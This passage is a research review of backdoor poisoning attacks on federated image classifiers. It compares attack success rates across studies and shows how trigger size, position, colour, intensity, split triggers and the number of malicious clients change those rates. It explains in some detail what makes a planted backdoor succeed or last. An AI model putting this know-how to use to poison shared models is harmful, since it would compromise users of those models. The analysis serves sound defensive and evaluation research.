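Without a defence, a hit rate near one is therefore possible but not guaranteed. The 99.4% result shows that the network can learn this pattern almost perfectly. In the multi-shot attack, the poisoned updates were of ordinary size, about a third of the rounds had no malicious client, and honest updates kept changing the model between poisoned ones.

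The averaging, rather than a shortage of stamped images, seems to explain the lower figure. Ten malicious clients with up to 500 images each, about 31% of them stamped, had roughly 1,560 stamped images, or 3% of CIFAR-10's training set. That is six times the 0.5% at which four of the six attacks Li's group tested came close to 100% in pooled training. The comparison is rough because the networks and triggers were different.

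In the toy model, a hit rate of 58.2% corresponds to a δ of about 5.4, and 99.4% to a δ of about 10. So less than doubling the signal could turn a mediocre attack into a nearly perfect one.

Results with other ways of combining the updates support this. RFA replaces the average with a kind of median that should resist outliers, yet with the same pattern and malicious fraction, the multi-shot attack did better against it, reaching 81.0% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on FEMNIST. This is possibly because RFA moved the global model further in each round. Dao's group fixed the server's learning rate at 0.1 for the defences that use one, and found that a higher rate strengthens the attack on plain averaging. They did not test this explanation for RFA.

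### When the early layers are frozen

The network must also be able to detect the pattern. The early layers of an image network pick out simple shapes and textures, and the last layers combine these into a class. In federated transfer learning, the server trains the early layers on public data and freezes them, while the clients train only the last few. A malicious client therefore cannot create a new detector for its pattern.

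Arazzi, Koffas and colleagues (2024) tested this arrangement in *Let's Focus*, with ten clients, three of them malicious. The server trained a ResNet-18 on half of the training images, and the clients shared the other half. Besides CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, and SVHN, which contains photos of house numbers.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
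|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern | 13.3% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Square | 17.6% | 11.6% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| Watermark | 19.3% | 12.9% | 9.7% | 4.1% |
| Patch built from target-class features | 91.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 86.5% |

The plain patterns had very little effect, perhaps even less than the table suggests. Arazzi and colleagues define the success rate as a share of all poisoned samples but don't say whether they excluded images that already belonged to the target class. If they included them, a model without a backdoor would score about 10% on CIFAR-10, and 13.3% would correspond to a success rate of only about 4% on images from other classes.

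The pixel pattern did lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 81.8% to 77.9%. If the frozen layers pass on almost nothing about the pattern, the last layers receive nearly the same features from a stamped truck labeled "bird" as from an ordinary truck with the wrong label. The stamped image then acts as label noise instead of creating a backdoor, and training on it makes the model slightly more likely to classify any truck as a bird.

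This suggests that the early layers normally learn to detect the pattern, which fits the BadNets finding that some first-layer filters responded almost only to it. But Arazzi and colleagues don't report a run with the same patterns and unfrozen layers, so their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing. Seddik and Seddik did compare training with and without feature learning, though in a centralised setting. On data generated to match the 3s and 8s of MNIST, with 1% of one class poisoned and the same trigger in both cases, the success rate was 97% when the model could learn a new feature and 15% when it could not. They also trained a neural network both ways on several image sets, and the backdoor worked with a weaker trigger when the network could learn features.

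Their theory also predicts how much stronger the trigger must be to keep the same success rate with fewer poisoned images. With a hundredth of the images, it must be 10 times as strong if the features are frozen, but only about 3.2 times as strong if they are learned. This is because the required strength grows with the square root of the reduction for frozen features and with the fourth root for learned ones. Freezing therefore makes a backdoor harder to plant, but not impossible. Arazzi and colleagues overstate the protection when they expect the frozen network to discard any new feature, since a large enough change to the image will usually affect some feature that the network already has.

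Their own attack builds a patch from features of the target class and places it over the part of the image that matters most to the classifier. A similar patch in a fixed corner reached a hit rate of 32.3% on CIFAR-10. Also covering the main subject with noise raised this to 40.0%, and putting the patch itself over the subject gave 91.1%. In the toy model, covering the subject lowers the margin the trigger must overcome, and the target-class features raise δ.

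It is unclear how much of that 91.1% is due to the backdoor. With only one malicious client among 100, the attack still had a success rate above 60% on every dataset, which Arazzi and colleagues take as a sign of its strength. It could also mean that poisoning contributes little or nothing because the patch itself fools the frozen network. Measuring the success rate on a model with no malicious clients would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

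### How a hit rate can mislead

Reporting only the peak ASR can make an attack look stronger, because the highest value over hundreds of rounds partly reflects luck, such as a round in which the server happened to pick several malicious clients. In Dao's benchmark, the late average for the undefended CIFAR-10 attack is 12 percentage points below the peak. With a defence called robust learning rate, the peak was 100% and the late average was 11.3%. The late average can also mislead, because it hides a backdoor that worked for a while and then disappeared. Anyone who downloaded the model while the backdoor worked would still have the compromised copy.

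Counting images from the target class usually inflates the success rate of a weak attack, but it can also make a strong attack look weaker. Khaddaj and colleagues stamped the trigger on their whole validation set and reported how often the model still gave the true label, which was 10.67% of the time for one attack. Subtracting that from 100% gives an apparent success rate of about 89%, but a tenth of the images already belonged to the target class, and a perfect backdoor would label those correctly. If the model did so, only the remaining 0.67 percentage points came from the other 90% of images, so fewer than 1% of the images from other classes kept their true label.

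A model that overpredicts the target class is harder to spot. Suppose an attack makes the model label 10% of all images from other classes "bird", with or without the pattern. The ASR then includes 10 percentage points unrelated to the trigger. Clean accuracy falls by at most 9 points, which a researcher might blame on uneven client data. Researchers can check for this by counting how often the model assigns the target label to the same images without the stamp, and can then report both rates. Dao's group tabulate clean accuracy from runs without an attack, so readers cannot tell from those figures whether overprediction contributed to the 99.4% in the single-shot test.

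The baseline also depends on the trigger. Seddik and Seddik point out that a trigger may happen to push images toward the target class even in an unpoisoned classifier, and that a strong enough trigger of this kind succeeds every time. They don't count this as a backdoor.

Stamping the trigger after normalisation, the rescaling of pixel values before training, can produce a pattern that no image file can contain. Suppose the original values run from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the software subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.25. White becomes 2. If the attack code then stamps the value 1 as white, the colour on the original scale is 0.75, a light grey. If it stamps the value 3, the colour is 1.25, which is brighter than white. The measured success rate for that pattern may be high, but nobody could apply it to a photograph. Dao and colleagues found a related error in the published code of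 A3FL, an attack that tunes its trigger during training. The code allowed pixel values from −2 to 2 when only values from 0 to 1 were possible, and the attack became significantly weaker when they corrected it.

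## How many malicious clients are needed, and does splitting the pattern among them help?

One malicious client can be enough if it enlarges its update or takes part often. Without enlarged updates, an attacker does better with more clients, mainly because more malicious updates are included in the average. In 2020, Xie and colleagues reported that several clients do even better if each trains on only a piece of the trigger. In November 2026, Lian and colleagues found that most of this advantage came from the extra clients, and that splitting the trigger can help or hurt depending on where the pieces are placed.

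### From malicious clients to malicious updates

A malicious client can only affect the model in rounds when the server picks it. Suppose the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random and four of the 100 are malicious. The chance that it picks none of the four is

(90/100) × (89/99) × (88/98) × (87/97) = 65%

so at least one malicious client takes part in the other 35% of rounds. The same calculation works for other numbers of attackers.

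| Malicious clients out of 100 | Rounds with at least one | Average per round | Expected updates in 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 20 |
| 4 | 35% | 0.4 | 80 |
| 10 | 67% | 1 | 200 |
| 14 | 80% | 1.4 | 280 |
| 20 | 90% | 2 | 400 |

Luck matters most for a lone attacker, who can expect to be selected 20 times in 200 rounds but might easily be selected 12 or 28 times. Attackers who need to act together have a harder time, because all four malicious clients would be selected in the same round only about once in 18,700 rounds.

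If the server weights all updates equally, the malicious clients' average share of the total weight equals the fraction of clients that are malicious, no matter how many clients the server picks per round. Picking more clients makes the attack steadier, because more rounds include an attacker, but gives each update less weight. Dao and colleagues used a malicious fraction of 10% in both their FEMNIST and CIFAR-10 tests. About 96% of rounds included an attacker in the FEMNIST test, which had 30 clients per round, compared with 67% in the CIFAR-10 test.

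*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* compared random selection with an attacker who appears at fixed intervals, at the same average rate. The fixed schedule was slightly more effective, but the two attacks behaved similarly.

### How small a share is enough?

An attacker who scales up the malicious updates needs far fewer clients. In tests of semantic backdoors, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that model replacement with 1% of the clients worked as well as data poisoning with 20%. This is plausible given how much each update counts. If 10 of 100 clients take part in each round, a single malicious client takes part once every ten rounds on average. Scaling its update by 100 makes it count as much as 100 ordinary updates, which averages to ten per round. Twenty malicious clients that don't scale their updates contribute an average of two per round.

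A later test was less favourable to the attacker. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* used handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker enlarged the malicious updates and tried to make the model classify 7s by 30 particular writers as 1s. The researchers compared malicious fractions of 3.3% and 0.33%, which put an attacker in every round or in every tenth round. The attack's success depended heavily on this fraction and declined as the fraction fell below 1%.

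The 1% figures in these two studies are hard to compare. One client in 100 and 0.33% of 3,383 clients both produce about one malicious update every ten rounds, so attackers took part about as often in the weaker attack. A more likely reason it was weaker is that honest clients in the digit test could hold the same writers' 7s with correct labels, and training on them worked against the backdoor. Adding more target writers also made the attack harder. Honest clients don't have pictures with the attacker's white strips, so 1% is probably not a threshold for pixel patterns.

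Lai (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, reports that an attack called CollaPois succeeds with few compromised clients. The malicious clients share one backdoored model and all pull the global model towards it. The attack benefits from non-IID data, perhaps because honest updates then point in many directions while the malicious ones stay aligned. Lai also found that the backdoor is a greater risk for honest clients whose data resemble the attackers'.

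Lian and colleagues tested CollaPois with 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% of clients malicious. The FEMNIST test had 3,400 clients, and the server picked 1% of them per round. At 0.5%, 17 clients were malicious, and about 16% of rounds would include at least one of them. These clients coordinate and directly manipulate their updates, so the result doesn't show that 17 clients could succeed merely by training on stamped images. Lian and colleagues also measured success for each client and averaged the results, which makes their scores hard to compare with an ordinary attack success rate (ASR).

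### What share could an attacker control?

An attacker who controls 10% of the clients is easy to simulate but implausible for a phone keyboard. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) note that Google's Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of its clients would control 250 million phones. They put the realistic limit at 0.1% of clients for an attacker who can only change the data on a device, and at 0.01% for one who breaks into the device and edits its model updates.

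For Gboard, 0.01% would still be 100,000 phones. The hardware alone would cost $2.5 million at the roughly $25 per device that Shejwalkar and colleagues assume. The attacker would also have to take control of each phone's operating system, evade security checks, and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. The same team could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach a much larger share of phones, but could probably control the server too, and then wouldn't need malicious clients.

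These limits are expert judgements based on surveys and discussions, not counts of compromised phones, and two of the study's four authors worked at Google. The limits also assume that the operator can keep out fake accounts. The study's experiments test attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy rather than backdoors, but they show that a tiny fraction of clients can do damage. When 0.01% of clients sent manipulated updates, the accuracy of plain averaging on FEMNIST fell from 83.4% to 73.4%.

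A group of hospitals or banks might have ten members who all take part in every round, so a single dishonest member would make up 10% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider this kind of attack unlikely because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. Their argument concerns how often such an attack would happen and gives little indication of how much damage one compromised member could do. Simulations with 100 clients and several attackers are closer to this setting than to a phone network, although they usually select clients at random, as a phone network does.

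### One trigger in four pieces

Xie and colleagues proposed the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which an attacker who controls several clients gives each one a piece of the trigger. On CIFAR-10, each of four malicious clients stamps only one of the trigger's four white strips on its training images and labels them "bird". No client trains on the whole trigger, but the attacker later activates the backdoor by stamping all four strips on an image.

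They compared this with a single attacker who trained on the whole trigger, and matched the total number of white pixels in the training images. With 5 stamped images per batch of 64, the CIFAR-10 comparison looks like this:

| | One attacker, whole trigger | Four attackers, one strip each |
|---|---|---|
| White pixels per stamped image | 24 | 6 |
| Stamped images, counting one batch per attacker | 5 | 20 |
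| White pixels in those images | 120 | 120 |
| Malicious updates in a multi-shot round | 1 | 4 |

Both attacks stamp the same total number of pixels, but the split attack uses four times as many stamped images and malicious updates. In the multi-shot tests, the attackers also took part in every round, whereas a server that picked clients at random would almost never select all four in the same round.

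Under these conditions, the split attack had a higher success rate on all three image sets and on a set of loan records. It also did better when Xie and colleagues used the letters of a logo as the four pieces. In the single-shot test on MNIST, the four attackers sent their enlarged updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single attacker sent one in round 18. Fifty rounds later, the split attack still worked on 89% of stamped images, compared with 21% for the single-attacker version. The split attack was better at getting past two aggregation rules meant to limit malicious updates, and the researchers took this as evidence of stealth.

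In an appendix to the paper, the single attacker also sends four updates. When that attacker also stamped the trigger on about a quarter as many images in each batch, the split attack did better on MNIST and the loan records, but the whole trigger did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. When the single attacker instead used a quarter of its data for each update, the split attack lasted longer. Xie and colleagues note that this comparison isn't fully fair either, since one client attacks four times while the clients in the split attack each attack once. The mixed results already suggested that much of the split attack's advantage might come from the number of updates.

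### The split attack under random selection

Dao and colleagues gave both attacks the same malicious fraction, 10%, and let the server pick clients at random. The complete triggers had equally many pixels. The split attack did much worse:

| Average ASR over the last 30 rounds of the attack | Whole trigger | Split trigger |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 37.8% |
| FEMNIST | 65.2% | 0.2% |

They attribute this to the attackers' irregular participation. When one piece of the pattern arrives three rounds after another, the updates no longer reinforce each other consistently. They report that the split attack became stronger and lasted longer when they made the attackers take part together, as in the original experiments, but they give no figures.

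Random client selection probably isn't the whole explanation. Lian and colleagues also used it, and in their CIFAR-10 test with a ResNet-18, the split attack ended less than one percentage point behind the whole trigger. The collapse on FEMNIST resembles their results on small networks, which often failed to learn the pieces unless the malicious clients trained for longer. Dao's group used a small network on FEMNIST, and each stamped image in the split attack carried only part of the trigger. The weak signal in each image may therefore have mattered as much as when the malicious clients were selected.

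### More attackers or smaller pieces?

Lian and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of coordinated backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with a whole one used by the same attackers. They also examined 15 papers that used DBA to test a defence or as a baseline for a new attack. Four of those papers didn't report how many clients ran it, and eight didn't say whether those clients were selected at random or deliberately included.

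Their own experiments add the missing comparison. The main tests had 100 clients, of whom the server picked ten per round, and malicious updates of ordinary size. The main comparison used three attacks:

- One attacker trains on the whole trigger.
- Four attackers all train on the whole trigger.
- Four attackers each train on one of its four strips.

All three used the same clients, data and order of selection. The first two differed only in the number of malicious clients, so comparing them shows the effect of adding malicious clients. The last two used the same malicious clients, stamped images and number of updates, so comparing them shows the effect of splitting the pattern. The table gives the average success rate of the whole trigger after 200 rounds with random selection.

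| Image set and network | One attacker, whole | Four attackers, whole | Four attackers, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 86.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 41.5% | 92.0% | 36.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 63.9% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 29.9% | 94.4% | 40.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3% | 81.1% | 75.4% |

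Lian and colleagues found that adding attackers helped in all 30 combinations of image set, network, participation rule and time of measurement that they tested. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. It was smallest where a single attacker was already doing well and largest in a test with 14 attackers. With four attackers, the gain was at most 64.6 points.

The split attack's low average success rates on the small convolutional networks are misleading. On MNIST, its average of 36.0% has a standard deviation of 49.2 points, because in each run the backdoor either worked or failed almost completely. The researchers had also chosen the length of malicious training to suit the whole trigger, and with more passes over the data the split attack did as well as the whole-trigger attack. In the settings where they tuned both attacks equally, splitting changed the average success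 rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

Each stamped image in the split attack has only a quarter of the white pixels, which could make the comparison unfair to DBA. Lian and colleagues therefore also tested four attackers who put the whole trigger on a quarter as many images. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split attack was 5.8 points ahead of this version when the attack ended but 1.5 points behind after another 100 honest rounds. Matching the pixels is useful for understanding what the network learns, but it weakens the whole trigger for no practical reason, since an attacker can add white pixels freely but has few clients and few chances to take part.

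They also repeated the single-shot test, with enlarged updates in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7, on CIFAR-10. After 100 more rounds, the four split attackers were 8.5 points ahead of a single attacker who had struck once, which reproduces the 2020 result. But four attackers with the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that same single attacker. One client that struck four times with the whole trigger came within 6.1 points of these four, and about 7 points ahead of the four split attackers. The number of poisoned updates therefore seems to matter more than the number of clients that send them. (The optimiser settings differed from those in the original experiment, and one of the five single-attacker runs failed.)

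The weight of each update matters too. A single unscaled attacker among 100 clients reached 51.5% on CIFAR-10, not far below the 58.2% that ten attackers reached in the test by Dao and colleagues. The single attacker contributed about 20 updates, each with a weight of one tenth, for a total weight of 2. The ten attackers contributed about 300 updates. If their test used a server learning rate of 0.1 for plain averaging, as it did for the defences, each update had a weight of one hundredth, for a total weight of 3. That would explain the similar results, though the two tests also differed in other ways, including the trigger and the share of stamped images.

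By this estimate, an attacker with 0.1% of the clients would need about 2,000 rounds to accumulate the same weight as the lone attacker did in 200, and one with 0.01% would need 20,000. These figures underestimate the time needed, because honest training has more time to weaken the backdoor between malicious updates. An attacker with a realistic share of a phone network would probably have to enlarge its updates.

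The effect of adding attackers had the same sign in all five runs of every configuration. With only five runs for each configuration, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.0625 even when all of them agree, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The consistency across image sets and networks makes chance an unlikely explanation, although the configurations aren't independent. The experiments cover only pixel patches on images, so they don't show whether splitting helps with other kinds of trigger.

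### What split training leaves in the model

Xie and colleagues were struck that the whole trigger worked better than any single strip, although no client had trained on the whole pattern. In their example, the model still classified a handwritten 4 as a 4 with any one strip added, but as a 2 with all four. This could suggest that the model had learned to respond to the combination of strips.

Lian and colleagues tested this by measuring the success rate of every combination of strips. The best single strip had a median of 86% of the whole trigger's success rate in models trained on pieces, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. One strip alone reached a success rate of at least 80% in 19 of the 60 models trained on pieces and in none of the 60 trained on the whole trigger. No model met their criterion for needing all the pieces, which was that the whole trigger reached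 80% and every smaller combination stayed at or below 20%.

Split training therefore mostly produces several triggers that each work fairly well alone. A client that has only the top left strip trains the model to associate that strip with the label "bird", and nothing in its data makes the label depend on the other three strips. A client with the whole trigger has no images in which one strip appears alone, so its model can learn a rule that depends on several strips together.

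The toy model of margins gives a rough idea of how much the other strips add to the best one. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the split-trained models had an average ASR of about 86% with the whole trigger and would have about 76% with the best strip alone. These rates correspond to pushes of 7.2 and 6.4, so the best of the four strips supplies almost nine tenths of the push. In models trained on the whole trigger, the best strip supplies only about half.

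Other attacks give the malicious clients overlapping pieces of the trigger. Lian and colleagues split a trigger into four strips, which can form 14 combinations of one to three strips, and gave each of 14 attackers a different combination. At the end of the attack, this was 1.0 point better on CIFAR-10 than giving all 14 attackers the whole trigger. Going from one attacker to 14 with the whole trigger added 48.7 points.

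### Why the position of the pieces matters

The strips in these tests sat close together near the top left corner, as in the original attack. Lian and colleagues then placed one strip in each corner of the image. The table shows the split attack's lead, in percentage points, over the same four attackers using the whole trigger. Each cell gives the lead at the end of the attack and then after 100 honest rounds.

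| Image set and network | Strips close together | Strips in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.6, then −9.6 | +7.1, then +16.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | −5.7, then −16.5 | +5.8, then +10.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in grey, ResNet-18 | −1.2, then −7.0 | +6.8, then +18.5 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | −1.2, then −1.3 | +1.5, then +2.6 |

With the corner layout, the split attack did better than the whole-trigger attack in every run of these four tests. Moving the strips hardly affected attackers who trained on the whole trigger. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the move raised their success rate after 100 honest rounds by 2.3 points, while the split attack's rose by 28.5 points. With an intermediate layout, in which the strips were eight pixels apart, the split attack led by 3.8 points.

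One possible explanation is that strips close together produce similar responses in a convolutional network's small filters. A detector for one strip may then also respond to its neighbours, so four strips give little more evidence than one. Strips in distant corners may require more separate detectors, whose contributions add up when all four strips are present. If an attacker always stamps all four strips together, the network doesn't have to learn each one, since a few may be enough to fit the training images.

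Some of the measurements fit this account. In split-trained ResNet-18 models, after a mild repair that hardly changed the hit rates, the best single strip in the compact layout worked on 70.5% of images, and all four strips together worked on 85.9%. In the corner layout, the best single strip did slightly worse (65.0%), but all four together did better (92.3%).

Xie and colleagues had found the opposite. In their single-shot tests, pieces in the four corners gave low success rates on all three image sets, and they suggested that a network built from local filters cannot connect pieces so far apart. The two studies agree on small networks. In the 2026 tests by Lian and colleagues, the corner layout also left the split attack about 63 points behind on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but they didn't repeat those tests with the longer malicious training that had made the compact split work.

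On CIFAR-10, the two studies conflict directly. The 2020 attackers each sent one enlarged update, while the 2026 attackers sent about 80 ordinary updates in total, which may have given the network more chances to learn four separate strips. No one has tested the corner layout under both schedules with everything else equal. Lian and colleagues added the corner tests after seeing their main results and describe them as exploratory. Moving the strips to the corners put them both farther apart and closer to the edges of the image, so we can't tell from these tests which change helped.

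## How do the size, position and colour of the pattern change the hit rate?

The pattern usually covers about 2% of the image. Making it larger adds little to the hit rate, but a pattern of only a few pixels can fail. Placing the pattern over the main object can also ruin the attack. Colour affects the hit rate too, and a pattern tuned to the model can work on nearly every image, while a plain square of the same size works on little more than half.

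### How big is the pattern?

Dao and colleagues used a bigger square on bigger images. Xie and colleagues also scaled their four strips with image size, and the strips together cover almost the same area as the square.

| Image set | Pixels in the image | Square pattern | Four strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (square), MNIST (strips) | 28×28 = 784 | 4×4 = 16 (2.0%) | 4 × (4×1) = 16 (2.0%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 = 1,024 | 5×5 = 25 (2.4%) | 4 × (6×1) = 24 (2.3%) |
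| Tiny-ImageNet | 64×64 = 4,096 | 10×10 = 100 (2.4%) | 4 × (10×2) = 80 (2.0%) |

Xie and colleagues also varied the width of the strips in their single-shot attack and kept everything else fixed. The attack success rate (ASR) rose with the width, then levelled off, on all three image sets. On MNIST, strips one pixel wide did badly. A single attacker that trained on all four of those pixels also had little success, and its ASR fell below 10% within four rounds.

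A backdoor can work with fewer than four pixels. In BadNets, a single bright pixel triggered the backdoor on nearly every image, but Gu's team trained the whole network on pooled data, and no honest clients trained it afterwards.

The levelling off makes sense if the client stops strengthening the backdoor once its own stamped images come out right. Say that this takes a total push of 10 towards the target label. With 5 white pixels, each has to contribute 2, and with 20 pixels, each has to contribute only 0.5. The total is 10 either way, and averaging shrinks both by the same factor. Extra pixels then make the pattern easier to learn but don't make the finished backdoor much stronger. (This is the logic of a simple linear model, and a deep network follows it only roughly.)

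A larger trigger can also lower the ASR. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *DBA-DFL*, tested split triggers in decentralised federated learning, where there is no server and each client averages its model with its neighbours'. The ASR rose as each attacker's piece of the trigger grew from size 1 to 4, then fell from 4 to 12. They don't explain the fall.

The pattern seems unlikely to have started covering the object. If the pieces were strips one pixel high, as in Xie's design, four strips 12 pixels wide would cover 48 pixels, or 4.7% of a CIFAR-10 image. Covering the object can also help an attacker, as it did for Arazzi and colleagues.

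Cropping doesn't explain the fall well either. A common training recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a four-pixel border around the image and then cuts out a random 32×32 window. If the client stamps the image first, a 5×5 square in the corner stays whole in only 31% of the crops, because the window can start in nine places along each axis and only five of them keep the edge the square touches. But part of the square always remains, whereas a 4×4 square in the same corner would disappear entirely in 21% of the crops. Cropping should therefore harm small patterns more than large ones.

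Overfitting is harder to rule out. A large pattern is so easy to recognise that a client might learn a rule that fits its own stamped images but works poorly once its neighbours average its model with theirs. Nobody has tested this. The hit rate may fall only in training without a server, since Xie and colleagues, who used one, saw only a plateau.

### Size or dose?

A larger pattern also puts more trigger pixels into the training data, unless the attacker stamps fewer images. The dose is the number of trigger pixels per stamped image multiplied by the number of stamped images. Stamping 4 pixels on 400 images gives the same dose as stamping 16 pixels on 100 images, 1,600, but each stamped image then gives the network much less signal to learn from.

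In the width test by Xie and colleagues, size and dose rose together because the number of stamped images stayed the same. On CIFAR-10, one batch from each of the four attackers contains 20 stamped images, so strips one pixel wide give a dose of 20 pixels, strips six wide give 120, and strips twelve wide give 240. The rise in ASR could come from the size or the dose. Their test of the poisoning ratio also changed the dose, because it varied the number of stamped images while keeping the size fixed.

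They did hold the dose nearly constant when they compared split and whole triggers. The split attack's total dose was 96.4% of the whole-trigger attack's on MNIST and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. Dao and colleagues instead stamped the same share of each batch in both attacks, so a client with only a piece of the trigger delivered a smaller dose.

The main experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closest to varying size at a constant dose. Ten of 40 clients were attackers, and the researchers stamped extra images where needed so that every attack used the same total number of trigger pixels. In the plain split attack, the ten attackers split one trigger between them. In Liu's own version, the attackers formed three groups and each group split a complete trigger between its members, so the pieces were about three times as large. The table gives the hit rates for two methods of decentralised training, with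 the clients connected in a ring.

| Each attacker's piece | Swift | DSGD |
|---|---|---|
| About a tenth of the trigger | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| About a third of the trigger | 80.1% | 83.1% |
| The whole trigger | 78.2% | 76.4% |

Hit rates differed by up to 14.5 percentage points between attacks with the same dose, so they don't depend on dose alone. They were lowest when the pieces were very small. The difference between the middle row and the last, which had a lower hit rate, is harder to interpret because grouping also places every piece of the trigger within each neighbourhood of the ring, and the attackers swapped pieces at random from round to round.

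### Corner or centre?

Position can decide whether a backdoor lasts. Xie and colleagues moved their pattern from the top left corner of the image to the centre and on to the bottom right corner. On MNIST, the ASR followed a U-shaped curve, high in the corners and low in the middle. Forty rounds after the attack, it was 91.57% for the top left corner and 1.45% for the centre. (The paper calls these two figures accuracy on the main task, but a ten-class model that guessed at random would get 10%, so they are almost certainly attack success rates.)

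Training by honest clients barely changes the model's response to white pixels in the black corner of an MNIST image, but it keeps adjusting the response to the centre, where the digit is. White strips that land on a white stroke also don't change the image.

The same thing happened with loan records, where Xie and colleagues used unusual values in certain columns as the trigger. The attack success rate was still 85.72% after 20 rounds when they chose columns that a model trained without the attack mostly ignores, such as the number of past bankruptcies, but it was 0% when they chose columns that matter for the prediction, such as the outstanding principal.

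The results for photographs were less regular. On Tiny-ImageNet, the U shape appeared only in the later measurement, 40 rounds after the attack, and Xie and colleagues don't report one for CIFAR-10. The corner of a photograph may contain sky, grass or part of the object, so it offers less protection than a black corner. Liu and colleagues also found a U-shaped curve in their decentralised tests, which they too attribute to overlap with the object.

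These results seem to contradict those of Arazzi and colleagues, whose patch worked far better over the main subject than in a corner. But that patch hid the subject and added features of the target class. Thin white strips leave most of a digit visible, so they are affected by the interference without hiding the evidence for the digit's true class.

Xie and colleagues also varied the gap between the strips. With no gap, the attack still succeeded on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but the backdoor faded sooner. On MNIST, the ASR dropped sharply at medium gaps because the lower right strip landed on the middle of the digit, so this drop is an effect of position. The largest gap puts a strip in each corner, and Xie's and Lian's results conflict for that layout.

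In tests by Liu and colleagues, the gap between the pieces of the pattern made little difference. They suggest that giving the pieces to different clients removes the relation between them. But Xie's attackers also held separate pieces, so this can't be why the two studies disagree. The attack schedule may explain the disagreement better, since Xie's attackers each sent one enlarged update while Liu's kept attacking throughout training.

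### Faint in training, strong in use

An attacker can also make the trigger fainter. *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning* (Shokri Kalisa, 2023), a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, varied how much the trigger changed each pixel, on a scale where 255 is the difference between black and white. The default trigger was a wave pattern covering the whole image. Each round had ten clients. One malicious client took part on a fixed schedule and added the trigger to half of its images. CIFAR-100, the hardest dataset in the table, has 100 classes of small photographs.

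| Strength in training | Strength in the test | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100% | about 100% | 97% |
| 20 | 20 | 90–95% | 95% | 35% |
| 10 | 10 | under 50% | about 80% | 8% |
| 100 | 20 | at most 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 100 | 100% | 100% | about 50% |
| 10 | 100 | 100% | 100% | almost none |

Training on a strong trigger and testing on a faint one destroyed the attack on all three sets. Doing the reverse usually gave a perfect score. A model trained on a fainter trigger gives it more weight, so the full-strength trigger then gets an extra push. (Tiny-ImageNet was an exception, as even a faint test after strong training lowered the hit rate only slightly.)

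The attack fails if the training trigger is too faint. With the test strength fixed at 100, the hit rate on CIFAR-100 was almost zero after training at strength 10, about 50% after 20, 100% after 60, and 97% after 100. Flynn and colleagues later found a similar rise and fall. The thesis's drop from 100% to 97% is small enough to be chance, but the collapse at faint test strengths is too large to be.

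This matters most for physical triggers. A sticker in shade or fog looks fainter than the clean white pattern that a client stamps on its images, so it might not trigger the backdoor if the attacker trained only on the clean version.

The wave pattern also shows why counting pixels can mislead. At strength 10, it alters nearly all of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, but by no more than 10,240 brightness levels in total per colour channel. A white 5×5 square on a black background alters 25 pixels by 255 levels each, or 6,375 in total. The wave covers about 40 times the area with a similar total change, and it is much harder to see.

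### Does the colour matter?

Most experiments used white and did not test whether another colour would work better. Xie and colleagues tried white, black and purple glasses as triggers on Tiny-ImageNet, but only to check that the split attack beat the whole trigger in each colour, which it did. On MNIST, white is the obvious choice because a black square would be invisible in a black corner.

In *Color Matters*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) ran a controlled test with a model that classified hair in photographs of celebrities as black, blond, brown or grey. Two of the ten clients were malicious. Each held 300 photographs with a mask or sunglasses added by image-editing software, the 300 originals, and 400 other ordinary photographs. In one series the attacker wanted the model to label black hair as blond, and in the other to label blond hair as black. Within each series, the researchers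 added the mask or sunglasses to the same photographs in black and in white.

The table gives the average ASR and its standard deviation after 200 rounds of training. In the defended setting, the server discarded updates far from the rest, and the attackers used a stronger training method designed to get past such a filter.

| Trigger and mislabeling | Black, no defence | White, no defence | Black, defended | White, defended |
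|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair as blond | 84.7 ± 11.1% | 91.7 ± 2.1% | 71.8 ± 35.5% | 86.1 ± 11.1% |
| Mask, blond hair as black | 99.9 ± 0.3% | 91.3 ± 4.2% | 99.8 ± 0.4% | 95.5 ± 0.8% |
| Sunglasses, black hair as blond | 87.9 ± 4.4% | 94.1 ± 2.3% | 90.1 ± 2.6% | 96.9 ± 2.2% |
| Sunglasses, blond hair as black | 96.6 ± 1.4% | 93.0 ± 1.1% | 97.7 ± 1.2% | 94.9 ± 1.2% |

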